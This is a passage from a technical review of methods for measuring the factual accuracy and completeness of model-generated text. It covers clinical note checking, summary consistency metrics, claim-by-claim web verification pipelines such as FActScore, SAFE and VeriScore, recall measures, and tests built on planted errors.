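Rewording the prompt and taking votes among several judgments did not help much. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one, as in claim recall. Both versions of this method still missed most of the notes with omissions. A pipeline flagged 24.6% of them and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the clean notes, while a single prompt with the same instructions flagged 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%.

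Overall ratings can hide this problem. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians and an LLM judge scored 150 generated intake notes from one dataset using the same rubrics. Their scores had Pearson correlations of 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the rubric. But a judge whose scores correlate with physicians' scores can still miss an omitted allergy.

### Checking claims against the patient's record

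*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison between a claim pipeline and clinicians. The researchers took the part of the discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay for 100 patients, and had a language model write its own version of each. They split both versions into 13,290 statements, some whole sentences and others single claims. For each statement, the VeriFact pipeline retrieves related facts from the patient's other notes, and the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. Three clinicians from a group of 25 also labelled each statement using the same labels, which took 1,618 hours.

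VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of statements, while the clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact because a consensus is less noisy than one person's labels, as in the meteorologists' audit. A single clinician would probably match the consensus more than 88.5% of the time.

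The clinicians agreed far less about errors than about correct statements. Agreement was 34% on single claims in the model-written texts that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported". If two clinicians out of three choose the same label, that counts as 33% agreement, so all three can seldom have agreed that a claim was unsupported. Selecting claims that someone objected to is bound to lower the figure, but the consensus on errors still usually came from a split vote. Most claims in these texts were supported, so a pipeline could reach a high overall score while being unreliable on the few unsupported claims, which matter most.

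Agreement on single claims was lower for the doctors' own texts, at 73.3%. The doctors had spoken to patients and read records that were missing from the dataset, so some of what they wrote may have been true but impossible to verify. Like claim precision in general, VeriFact's score doesn't measure omissions.

### Relevant summaries and accurate ones

Summaries of long documents show the same split between coverage and accuracy. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) had three annotators rate 408 model-written summaries of scientific papers and US government reports. The annotators scored each summary's relevance as the share of the reference summary's main ideas it contained, and its factual consistency as the share of its sentences that agreed with the source document.

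The annotators sorted errors into seven types from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), a study of news summaries. A sentence can have the wrong action, the wrong person or thing, or the wrong circumstances, such as a date. It can also contain a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing, a false link between events, information that is not in the source, or grammar so bad that the sentence has no clear meaning.

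The table shows Pearson correlations between five metrics and the annotators' scores. BARTScore measures how likely a summarisation model is to write the summary, given the source. Koh and colleagues further trained that model on the same kind of document. SummaC checks whether sentences in the source imply each sentence of the summary.

| Metric | Relevance, papers | Relevance, government reports | Consistency, papers | Consistency, government reports |
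|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| BLEU | 0.21 | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| BARTScore, trained further | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SummaC | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

ROUGE-1 was the best of the 14 metrics at predicting relevance, but none of the overlap metrics had a statistically significant correlation with factual consistency. Relevance, like omissions in clinical notes, is defined by comparison with the same reference that ROUGE uses, which gives ROUGE an advantage.

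A metric that misses factual errors can do harm when it guides development. Koh and colleagues gave some models only the source sentences that would maximise ROUGE. These models' summaries were generally more relevant, but often less accurate, than those of models that read the document from the start. Across all the models, 35% of paper summaries and 81% of government report summaries contained at least one factual error.

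SummaC was good at spotting wrong names and information from outside the source, while BARTScore was better at spotting false links between sentences. Averaging their scores raised the correlation with factual consistency from 0.32 to 0.38 for papers and from 0.51 to 0.59 for government reports. BARTScore needed the extra training, since without it the correlation on government reports was at most 0.23.

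### Rewriting a summary without changing its meaning

A consistency metric should give the same score to two summaries that make the same statements in different words. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six metrics this way on summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways:

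- paraphrasing it
- splitting complex sentences into simpler ones
- replacing common words with synonyms
- using a less varied vocabulary
- making it more concise
- adding negations that keep the meaning, as in changing "the court accepted the claim" to "the court did not reject the claim"
- inserting an unrelated sentence from the source

The source documents averaged between 5,200 and 16,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long for most of the metrics to process at once. The researchers therefore scored one summary sentence at a time. They retrieved the source sentences most similar to it, added the neighbouring sentences, scored the summary sentence against each passage and kept the highest score. A summary's score was the average of its sentences' scores.

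The table gives average scores for summaries of the judgments, where the metrics were least stable. MiniCheck and AlignScore are models trained to judge whether one text supports another, and UniEval scores a text by answering questions about its quality. The two versions of SummaC differ in how they combine sentence scores.

| Metric | Original | Synonyms | Paraphrased | More concise | Equivalent negations |
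|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

BARTScore tracked factual consistency well in the 2022 study, but its score fell by more than half when GPT-4o replaced some words with synonyms. Mujahid and colleagues used it without the extra training that had helped it in the earlier study. AlignScore's score fell by about a quarter on paraphrased summaries.

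MiniCheck and UniEval were stable under every edit except the negations, which cut their scores by 41% to 56% on all three kinds of document. Mujahid and colleagues interpret this as a failure to follow the logic of a sentence. But GPT-4o may sometimes have got the logic wrong and changed the meaning, in which case a lower score would be correct. Nobody checked the rewritten summaries by hand, so the test cannot separate the two explanations.

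Some of the other score changes may also be justified. Inserting a true sentence from the source raised SummaC-ZS from 0.38 to 0.48 on the judgments, which is reasonable for a metric that averages over sentences, since a larger share of the summary then has clear support.

As with the metrics for CT reports, stable scores under rewording do not prove that a metric is accurate, and this test contains no summaries with deliberate errors. The original summaries of the science fiction stories also scored low, averaging 0.18 on AlignScore and 0.56 on MiniCheck, even though experts wrote them. The evidence for a sentence about a whole plot can be spread over many pages, and a few retrieved passages will not contain all of it.

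The amount of text around each retrieved sentence also changed the results. For the same summaries and source documents, AlignScore's average for the judgments was 0.36 when it was given each retrieved sentence alone and 0.64 when it was also given the two sentences on either side.

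## Biographies and open-ended answers checked claim by claim against the web

A biography, or an answer to an open question about history, usually has neither a source document nor a reference report to check it against. By contrast, clinicians can check a consultation note against the conversation, and a radiologist's report can serve as the reference for a generated one. To score biographies and open-ended answers, researchers use claim-checking pipelines that find evidence on Wikipedia or through a search engine.

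Suppose a generated biography of Marie Curie contains the sentence "She was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes, an astonishing achievement." A typical pipeline takes five steps:

1. A language model splits the sentence into claims: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won two Nobel Prizes, and this was an astonishing achievement.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, which here means replacing "she" with "Marie Curie".
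3. A program searches for each claim and keeps the most relevant passages.
4. A model compares each claim with its passages and labels it supported or unsupported.
5. The program combines the labels into a score, in the simplest case claim precision.

The sentence scores 0.75 if the pipeline keeps the opinion as a claim and finds no page that supports it, and 1.00 if the pipeline discards opinions.

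### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues set the pattern for these pipelines in *FActScore* (2023). They had language models write biographies, split the text into "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each), and calculated the percentage that a reliable source supports. When people checked the facts, the ChatGPT of the time scored 58%. An automatic version, which looked up passages and asked a language model to judge each fact, estimated the human scores with an error below 2%.

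According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, the method assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Later work found problems with all three assumptions.

Jerry Wei and colleagues released SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024 for answers on any topic. It splits answers into claims as FActScore does, but adds steps that rewrite vague references and discard claims irrelevant to the question. It then checks the remaining claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a model writes five search queries, refining them as results come in, and keeps the top three results of each. SAFE also replaces FActScore's score with F1@K.

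Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both pipelines treat everything in a text as a checkable claim. For example, SAFE extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details of time and place that identify it. The extracting model sees up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can fill in names without a separate rewriting step. Song and colleagues also dropped SAFE's relevance check because it threw out good claims. Each claim serves as a search query, and a model labels it using up to ten Google results.

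Three raters compared the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. Song and colleagues had asked the raters to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. The researchers had also run SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the bad claims.

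### A score for short and long answers

Claim precision alone favors answers that say little. An answer with one true claim scores 1.00, and adding claims can't raise that score but can lower it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore to compare the small model Llama-3.1-8B with five versions trained with methods meant to improve accuracy. One of the five wrote biographies that averaged three words, and it had the highest claim precision of the six models, at 0.374. The original model scored 0.351 and supplied 12 supported claims per biography.

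F1@K is claim F1 with recall R = min(S / K, 1), the formula from the first section. S is the number of supported claims, and K is the target number of supported facts in a good answer.

The benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025) reports SAFE's results for two values of K. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1 at both, scoring 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5. Those two figures imply a recall of about 0.61, or roughly 39 supported facts per answer.

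The choice of K can decide which of two answers scores higher. Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and a long one makes 30, of which 21 are supported.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim precision | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| F1@10 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| F1@20 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| F1@40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The short answer scores higher if K is 14 or less and lower if K is 15 or more. As long as S is below K, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (T + K), where T is the total number of claims. At K = 20, the short answer scores 0.67, and adding claims raises its score if more than a third of them are supported. Adding ten claims, four of them supported, would raise its score to 0.70 but lower its precision from 1.00 to 0.70.

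Once S reaches K, recall can't rise further, and extra claims raise the score only if they are more accurate than the rest of the answer. The score has no penalty for length, so adding true but trivial claims never lowers it.

Song and colleagues set K for each kind of question to the median number of claims that their 16 models produced. It ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot requests to 32 for LongFact, a set of questions that ask for detailed answers. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5. One wrote about 9 sentences per answer and averaged 43.5, while the other wrote about 16 and averaged 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the shorter answers' lower recall.

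### What counts as a claim

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, tested the first two steps of the pipeline on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators sorted 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim. Krippendorff's alpha for their agreement was only 0.44 when they began practising, but it had reached 0.72 by the last round. In the final sample, 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim.

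The table compares four extractors, all run with GPT-4o. DnD splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt, and Claimify is Metropolitansky and Larson's own method.

| Extractor | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Factual sentences it extracted from | Other sentences it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 99.6% | 2.7% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
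| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% |

DnD extracted almost four times as many claims as VeriScore. In an answer with 100 sentences, 63 of them factual, SAFE would be expected to extract claims from all 63 and from about 35 of the other 37. VeriScore would extract claims from only 43 of the factual sentences and one of the others. Extracting extra claims can raise or lower precision, because opinions are usually marked unsupported, while trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number" are always marked supported. When VeriScore skips a sentence, an error in that sentence doesn't lower the answer's score.

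Claimify first removes unverifiable content, such as advice and opinions. It then looks for ambiguous sentences. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each. If the surrounding text doesn't settle the matter, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Finally, it splits what remains into claims and puts any context it inferred in brackets.

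Claimify's lead deserves some caution because the team that built it also designed the test, one team member was an annotator, and GPT-4o did much of the scoring. The difference between SAFE and VeriScore doesn't depend on Claimify and fits what Song and colleagues found.

Missing context is harder to detect. An extractor might take a sentence about a podcast on electric cars, in which John Smith argued for government regulation, and produce "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim reads well on its own, but a search could find that Smith opposes regulation of health care, and the pipeline would then reject a true statement. To test for this, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with all its context restored and ran both versions through search and labelling. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and the search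 engine. For another 7% to 10%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short claim did not support the full one. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" can pass because of a page about a building designer, when the original sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy.

There is also no one right level of detail for splitting a text into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, or more if "California exists" counts. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer about types of knowledge. They judged 39 cases faulty, because the claims were vague, repetitive or uninformative, or because SAFE had missed a claim. When an extractor repeats a true claim in five wordings, the answer gets credit for it five times.

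Claim extraction is also unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

### Claims for which the search finds nothing

If the search misses the page that confirms a true claim, the pipeline labels the claim unsupported, as it would a false one. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted nine (3%) and were inconclusive for the other 135. VeriScore would label both the contradicted and the inconclusive claims unsupported, 144 in all, though the search results contradicted only nine of them.

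The inconclusive claims include many that a historian could probably settle. One is that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results mentioned the era and stuffed tigers, but never together. Another is that Chuck Norris's 1968 karate title "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A search can confirm the title and the reputation, but can hardly confirm that one solidified the other. Claims like these are more common in explanations than in biographies. In samples of 200, claims from biographies averaged seven words and those from answers to general questions averaged twelve.

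Most pipelines also use only the short snippet of each page that a search engine displays. In Wan and colleagues' data, these snippets averaged 24 words, while the full pages averaged about 7,050. Their pipeline, FaStfact, downloads the pages and picks out the passages closest to the claim. To save effort, it first has the model that extracts the claims judge whether each one is true, and searches only when the model is unsure. The other claims are checked only against what the model learned in training, so a widely repeated falsehood could pass without a search.

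Switching the evidence source can change scores more than switching the model. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the claims in their biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web results. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims web pages had supported. The original model's precision dropped from 0.351 to 0.140, and the ranking of the models changed. Web pages also supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did, so the lower scores mostly reflect what the articles leave out.

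*FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to be more accurate, reported that replacing Google with Wikipedia in SAFE made very little difference. The correlation with SAFE's original counts was 0.93 for supported claims per answer and 0.82 for unsupported claims. This is compatible with Amatya and colleagues' finding, because a correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. The *FactAlign* pipeline could also search all of Wikipedia, and its questions were about well-defined objects, whereas Amatya and colleagues used one article per person.

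The labelling step also introduces errors. Two members of Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims, using the web results and no outside knowledge. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both labelled (Cohen's kappa of 0.50), so FActScore's first assumption, that support is beyond dispute, does not hold even when annotators have the evidence in front of them. Where they agreed, VeriScore had correctly labelled 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held for the biographies, a measured precision of 0.35 would correspond to about 0.57. This estimate is rough because the sample mixed two kinds of question and deliberately included equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims.

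### Two men named Dick Hanley

Even if every claim is labelled correctly, the overall score can be wrong. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a generated biography of Dick Hanley, who was supposedly born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has articles on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Each claim in the biography is supported by one of the two articles, so FActScore gives it 100%, even though the man it describes never existed.

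FActScore misses this because it checks each claim separately against the whole of Wikipedia. D-FActScore, Chiang and Lee's correction, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks each group against only the article that best matches it. In another case, a biography of the explorer John Hemming included the education of two other men with his name. Its score fell from 100% under FActScore to 71% under D-FActScore.

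To measure how common the problem is, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people in Wikipedia share. They gave language models passages about those people and asked for a biography. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models in both ways:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 94.8 | 78.4 |
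| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | 91.9 | 83.2 |

The two scores rank Llama and Tulu in opposite orders. Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which kept individual claims accurate, but Tulu was better at avoiding mixing up different people. Chiang and Lee's automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, though it was more lenient, giving Llama 86.4.

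These models are old, and the researchers chose the names to cause confusion, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. The flaw in the formula still affects any pipeline that labels claims one at a time, however, and D-FActScore fixes it only for people with the same name. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that about 14 million people live in Tokyo because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are right but the causal link is false, and a pipeline that splits the sentence into its two facts gives it full marks. Annotators of long summaries also looked for false links between events, which are likely to matter more in reports that explain causes than in biographies.

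### Same answers, different scores

Amatya and colleagues examined how much a score can change when the answers stay the same. Their long-form tests used 490 biographies and 248 answers to fact-seeking instructions from the Alpaca-Fact set.

VeriScore gives credit for true claims that have nothing to do with the question. One of the trained models, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, wrote that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named some famous designers. Web pages supported almost all of this, so the answer scored 0.93 for factual support, though it contained no facts about Suarez. In another answer, VeriScore counted near-duplicates such as "was an activist" and "was a community leader" as separate supported claims about the same woman.

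Depending on the model, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant, except for the model that wrote three-word biographies, which had one such case. When a language model filtered out the irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on the biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact.

Those drops are upper limits. In the audit of 300 claims, 99% of the claims the filter kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. Song and colleagues had dropped SAFE's relevance check for the same reason, so neither including nor omitting the check gives an accurate score.

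K matters as much, because it is a median and depends on which models are in the group. Amatya and colleagues calculated K from five groups of models they had scored during the study. For biographies, K was as low as 5, when the group included several versions of the terse model, and as high as 29, when the group was a single model. The original model's F1@K on the same biographies was 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. On Alpaca-Fact, where K ranged from 7 to 24, its score fell from 0.684 to 0.574.

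The five models that wrote at length stayed in the same order on the biographies at every K. At K = 20, the best and worst of them were 0.05 apart, less than half the shift caused by changing K alone. F1@K can therefore rank models within one study, but scores from different papers can't be compared unless they used the same K. Small differences within a study can also depend on K. After relevance filtering, one training method's gain over the original model was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23.

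Precision depends on a convention when an answer makes no claims, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Amatya and colleagues give such answers a precision of zero. On Alpaca-Fact, this gave the terse model a score of 0.101. Leaving out the empty answers raises it to 0.781, higher than any other model's score. The two figures imply that only about 13% of its answers, or roughly 32 of the 248, contained any claim. The lower score is fairer to a user who wanted an answer, and the higher one measures how often the model was right when it made a claim. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of empty answers alongside precision. Readers can then tell which of the two a score reflects.

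### Checking for missing facts

K sets how many facts an answer needs, but not which ones. Checking for specific facts requires a list of those expected and a way to tell whether the answer contains each one.

*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) addresses how to match expected answers to the generated text. In one example, the question asks which directors influenced European cinema between 1930 and 1970, and the expected answer lists Federico Fellini, Jean-Luc Godard, Ingmar Bergman and Ryszard Boleslawski. The generated answer refers to Fellini by a nickname and spells Boleslawski's name "Boleslavsky". It mentions Godard only as an influence on another director, and the Bergman it mentions is a different person. A program that searches for the names would find Godard and Bergman and miss the other two, so it would judge all four wrongly but still report the correct recall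 of two out of four.

LongRecall splits both texts into facts and checks the expected facts one at a time. It first picks the generated facts that share the most wording with the expected one and asks a language model whether any of them state it, alone or together. If not, it tries again with the generated facts closest in meaning. An expected fact that fails both rounds counts as missing.

Ardestani and colleagues compared LongRecall with word matching and with an LLM judge that received all the expected and generated facts in one prompt. On questions whose answers are lists of names from Wikipedia, the F1 score for identifying matches was 0.78 for word matching and 0.52 for the judge. LongRecall scored 0.86 with the same model as the judge and 0.91 with another. The judge often matched an expected fact with itself instead of with anything in the answer. On answers written by experts in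 full sentences, word matching scored 0.01, the judge 0.42 and LongRecall 0.53 to 0.55. As with clinical notes, word matching fails when the same fact can be phrased in many ways.

Another language model, Llama 3.3, supplied the labels treated as correct in this comparison. On 80 pairs of facts from each of two datasets, its labels agreed closely with the researchers' own (kappas of 0.87 and 0.82). The researchers' models date from 2024, and a newer judge might make fewer of these mistakes from a single prompt.

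LongRecall needs someone to supply the expected facts. For open questions, Jafari and colleagues take them from retrieved documents and weight them, as the first section described. With equal emphasis on the ratings for relevance (r) and centrality (s), the weight of a fact is:

w = (r − 1)/4 + (s − 1)/4

Suppose the list has three facts: why a scientist is famous (rated 5 and 5), where she studied (4 and 3), and the name of her street (2 and 1). Their weights are 2, 1.25 and 0.25. An answer that gives only the first fact has a plain recall of 0.33 and a weighted recall of 0.57, while one that gives the other two has 0.67 and 0.43. F1@K would be higher for the second answer for any K above one, because that answer has two supported claims instead of one.

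Jafari and colleagues found that models covered the few most important expected facts more reliably than the full list. With all facts weighted equally, none of the six models covered more than 11% of the expected facts in biographies, though the lists averaged only about 11 facts. Coverage may be low partly because the expected facts were extracted with a prompt for "something unusual about the topic", and a good short biography could leave out many such facts.

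The paper's own results also include exceptions to its general conclusion that models do much better on precision than on recall. On LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Faults in the list used to compute recall carry over to the score, and Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing or noisy documents distort it.

### How closely the pipelines match human checkers

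Wan and colleagues compared whole pipelines with human annotation on 400 answers from five datasets, ranging from biographies to essays and questions written by experts. For each answer, annotators decided which claims a pipeline should extract and whether each was correct. The comparison uses a variant called F1@K′, in which K′ is the number of claims that the annotators found in that particular answer:

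R = 2 / (1 + e^(γ × |S − K′|))

Here γ is a scaling constant. Recall falls when the number of supported claims is above or below K′, so a pipeline that inflates its count with duplicates scores lower. But K′ depends on the answer, so an answer with one true claim has a K′ of 1 and gets a full score. F1@K′ therefore tests pipelines for over-extraction but does not measure whether an answer covers its subject.

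The table shows four of the pipelines, all run with the same underlying model. FacTool is an earlier pipeline that also searches the web.

| | Average F1@K′ | Average difference in number of claims | Tokens used per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 0.792 | | |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 3.4 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 7.3 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 14.3 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 9.1 | 4,480 |

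All the older pipelines scored the answers higher than the annotators did. VeriScore erred in the opposite direction in the audit by Amatya and colleagues, where it rejected too many claims. The two results could both be correct, because the studies used different answers and different labelling models, and F1@K′ also depends on the number of claims. Together they suggest that VeriScore has no fixed bias that a user could correct for.

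FaStfact's average gap of 0.012 is small because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On biographies, FaStfact's score was 0.677 and the annotators' was 0.522. On the essays and open-ended questions of the HelloBench dataset, the scores were 0.774 and 0.889. Ignoring direction, the gaps across the five datasets average about 0.07, roughly six times as large. The annotators may also have started from FaStfact's output, since the results include counts of the claims they removed, added, revised or left unchanged. If so, the comparison favours FaStfact, as the weather study's comparison favoured Qwen's claim extraction.

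FaStfact gave individual claims the same label as the annotators 85.3% of the time, choosing from five labels that separate "refuted" from "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". Agreement rises to 92.9% when those three are merged. The two human annotators in Amatya and colleagues' audit agreed 78% of the time, but the audit's sample contained as many rejected claims as accepted ones, and people and pipelines disagree most on rejected claims.

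Biographies had the lowest agreement of the five datasets, at 68.7% on the exact label and 87.5% on the merged labels. Min and colleagues designed the first of these pipelines for biographies, and the claims in them are short and concrete. But many of the biographies are about little-known people, who have few web pages about them and for whom a model's own memory is least reliable.

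## Errors planted in correct answers

Audits of claim pipelines depend on annotators, who often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in correct answers. They can also vary the number of errors to test a metric, since a text with four errors should score lower than the same text with two. Radiology researchers planted errors to check whether judges can count false and missing findings, and others have planted false claims in reports to test human experts.

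A planted change may leave the text true, or make it clumsy as well as wrong. A metric that lowered its score after any edit would pass a test that used only planted errors, so a complete test also needs harmless rewordings.

### ROUGE scores that rise with the errors

*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a score for a summary's accuracy should lie between the scores of a random summary and a correct one, and fall as errors accumulate. This should hold for every common type of error and for different kinds of text, and the score should agree with human judgments.

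The test used 500 reference summaries from each of three collections: one-sentence BBC news summaries, longer news summaries and summaries of conversations. A program then planted up to one, two or three errors in each summary. Some errors concerned names and pronouns, such as calling the Irish prime minister Canadian. Others negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its opposite. Each metric compared the altered summaries with their sources.

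The table shows average scores for the BBC summaries with errors of the second kind. FEQA generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers.

| Metric | Original | Up to 1 error | Up to 2 errors | Up to 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 10.61 | 10.76 | 10.86 | 10.92 |
| ROUGE-L | 9.32 | 9.42 | 9.49 | 9.55 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.54 | 2.52 |
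| BERTScore | 83.76 | 83.56 | 83.38 | 83.26 |
| FEQA | 27.87 | 26.94 | 26.55 | 26.06 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose as the summaries got worse. Negating a verb adds words such as "did" and "not", which a news article is likely to contain, so the summary shares more words with the article. ROUGE-2 fell slightly, probably because the new words break up two-word sequences. ROUGE-1 also rose slightly on the longer news summaries but fell on the conversations. When the errors concerned names, it fell on all three collections.

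All these shifts are small, partly because the program often found nothing to change. At the highest level, the BBC summaries contained an average of 1.28 errors of this kind, and 15% of them contained none.

Gabriel and colleagues also tested the metrics on a language model's own errors, using 250 BBC summaries that annotators had checked. A good metric would have a clearly negative correlation with errors, but ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L again tended to be slightly higher for summaries with more errors. FEQA had fallen from 27.9 to 15.8 as planted name errors accumulated, yet its correlation with the model's own errors was 0.04. BERTScore did best, at −0.17. Planted errors therefore exposed bad metrics more reliably than they identified good ones. The annotations were also noisy. Three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.32 on a trial set of 30 summaries, and a single annotator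 checked the rest.

### Five versions of a hundred answers

At the French research institute EURECOM, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, ran a similar test on claim pipelines and LLM judges. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a reference answer drawn mostly from Wikipedia, and made five versions of every answer:

1. A language model rewords the reference answer without changing its meaning. This is version A0.
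2. A program marks the phrases that carry facts, such as dates, names and amounts, and skips any that share a word with the question.
3. A language model ranks the marked phrases by importance, and the program keeps roughly the top 80%.
4. The program divides these phrases into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important ones.
5. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible but wrong alternatives. This produces versions A1 to A4, each of which keeps the errors of the version before.

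One question asks from whom the United States won its independence, and the answer describes the Fourth of July holiday. A1 moves the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, A2 changes the year to 1781, and A3 calls the federal holiday "an unofficial event". British rule becomes Spanish rule only in A4, so the first three damaged versions still answer the question correctly. They also keep the name "Fourth of July" for an event in August, a contradiction that is often easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

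To check the corruptions, Gharsallah and colleagues had an expert write the same five versions for 20 questions. At each level of damage, two evaluators compared the expert's version with the program's, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fitted the intended amount of damage. They could also accept or reject both. Both evaluators accepted both versions in 32 of the 80 damaged pairs. Both preferred the program's version in six pairs and the expert's in three. This suggests that the program's errors fit the intended amount of damage about as well as an expert's, but the evaluators' agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.11).

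The claim pipeline in the main test is RAGAS, a widely used software package. It computes claim F1 using the reference answer as evidence. The researchers also built a cheaper variant, in which a language model splits the texts into claims and a small model labels them. The small model is trained to recognise whether one statement implies another. The LLM judges received the question, the reference answer and a rubric, and scored each version from 1 to 5 in whole numbers. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the level of damage. A perfect correlation is −1, because scores should fall as damage increases.

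| Measure | Language model | Pearson | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| LLM judge | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| LLM judge | Mistral Small 3.1, 24 billion | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| LLM judge | Phi-4, 14 billion | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claim F1, RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
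| Claim F1, cheaper variant | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claim F1, cheaper variant | Gemma 3, 12 billion | −0.82 | −0.96 |

Every claim pipeline beat every judge. Llama 3.3 gives the fairest comparison because it was used in both roles, with a tau of −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 in a pipeline. The comparison is still not exact, because in the pipeline Llama only splits the texts into claims and the small model checks them.

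The judges' scale may account for part of the gap, because it produces more ties than claim F1, which can take many more values. If a judge gives the five versions 5, 3, 3, 1 and 1, it never scores a worse version above a better one, but two of the ten pairs are tied, so the size of its tau is 0.80, or 0.89 with the common correction for ties. A judge with a five-point scale could therefore match Llama's −0.86 without reversing any pair. Reporting ties separately from reversals would show how much of the gap comes from ties.

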